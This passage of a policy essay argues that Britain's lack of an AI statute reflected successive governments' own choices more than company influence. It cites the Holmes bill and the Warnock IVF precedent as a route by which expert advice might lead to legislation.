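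Company influence does much less to explain why there was no statute. At the time of the Downing Street meeting, OpenAI's Sam Altman was asking the US Senate to require licences, and Anthropic soon asked it to require tests. If those executives had dictated British policy, it might well have been stricter. Companies benefited from a scheme they could leave at any time, but there is no public evidence that they insisted on it. Clifford's move to Anthropic three years later is weak evidence about his advice in 2023, though it is a good reason for stricter rules on such appointments.

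Three prime ministers from two parties, with different advisers, all put off legislation. Each wanted economic growth, and the last two also had to deal with a Trump administration hostile to AI regulation. The Institute made waiting easier, because ministers could point to real expertise and tests when asked what they were doing. A government with a majority can usually pass the bills it wants and ignore the others. Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, got a private member's bill to create an AI authority through the Lords in May 2024, but it died when Sunak called the election. The absence of a law in Britain was largely the government's own choice, whereas Congress failed to legislate because too many people could block a bill.

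The IVF precedent that Innes mentioned suggests that expert advice commissioned by ministers might change that choice. Ministers set up the committee, under the philosopher Mary Warnock, whose 1984 report led to the 1990 act. The Institute's letter is closer to that kind of advice than to a select committee report, because it came from the government's own experts and the prime minister chose to make it public.
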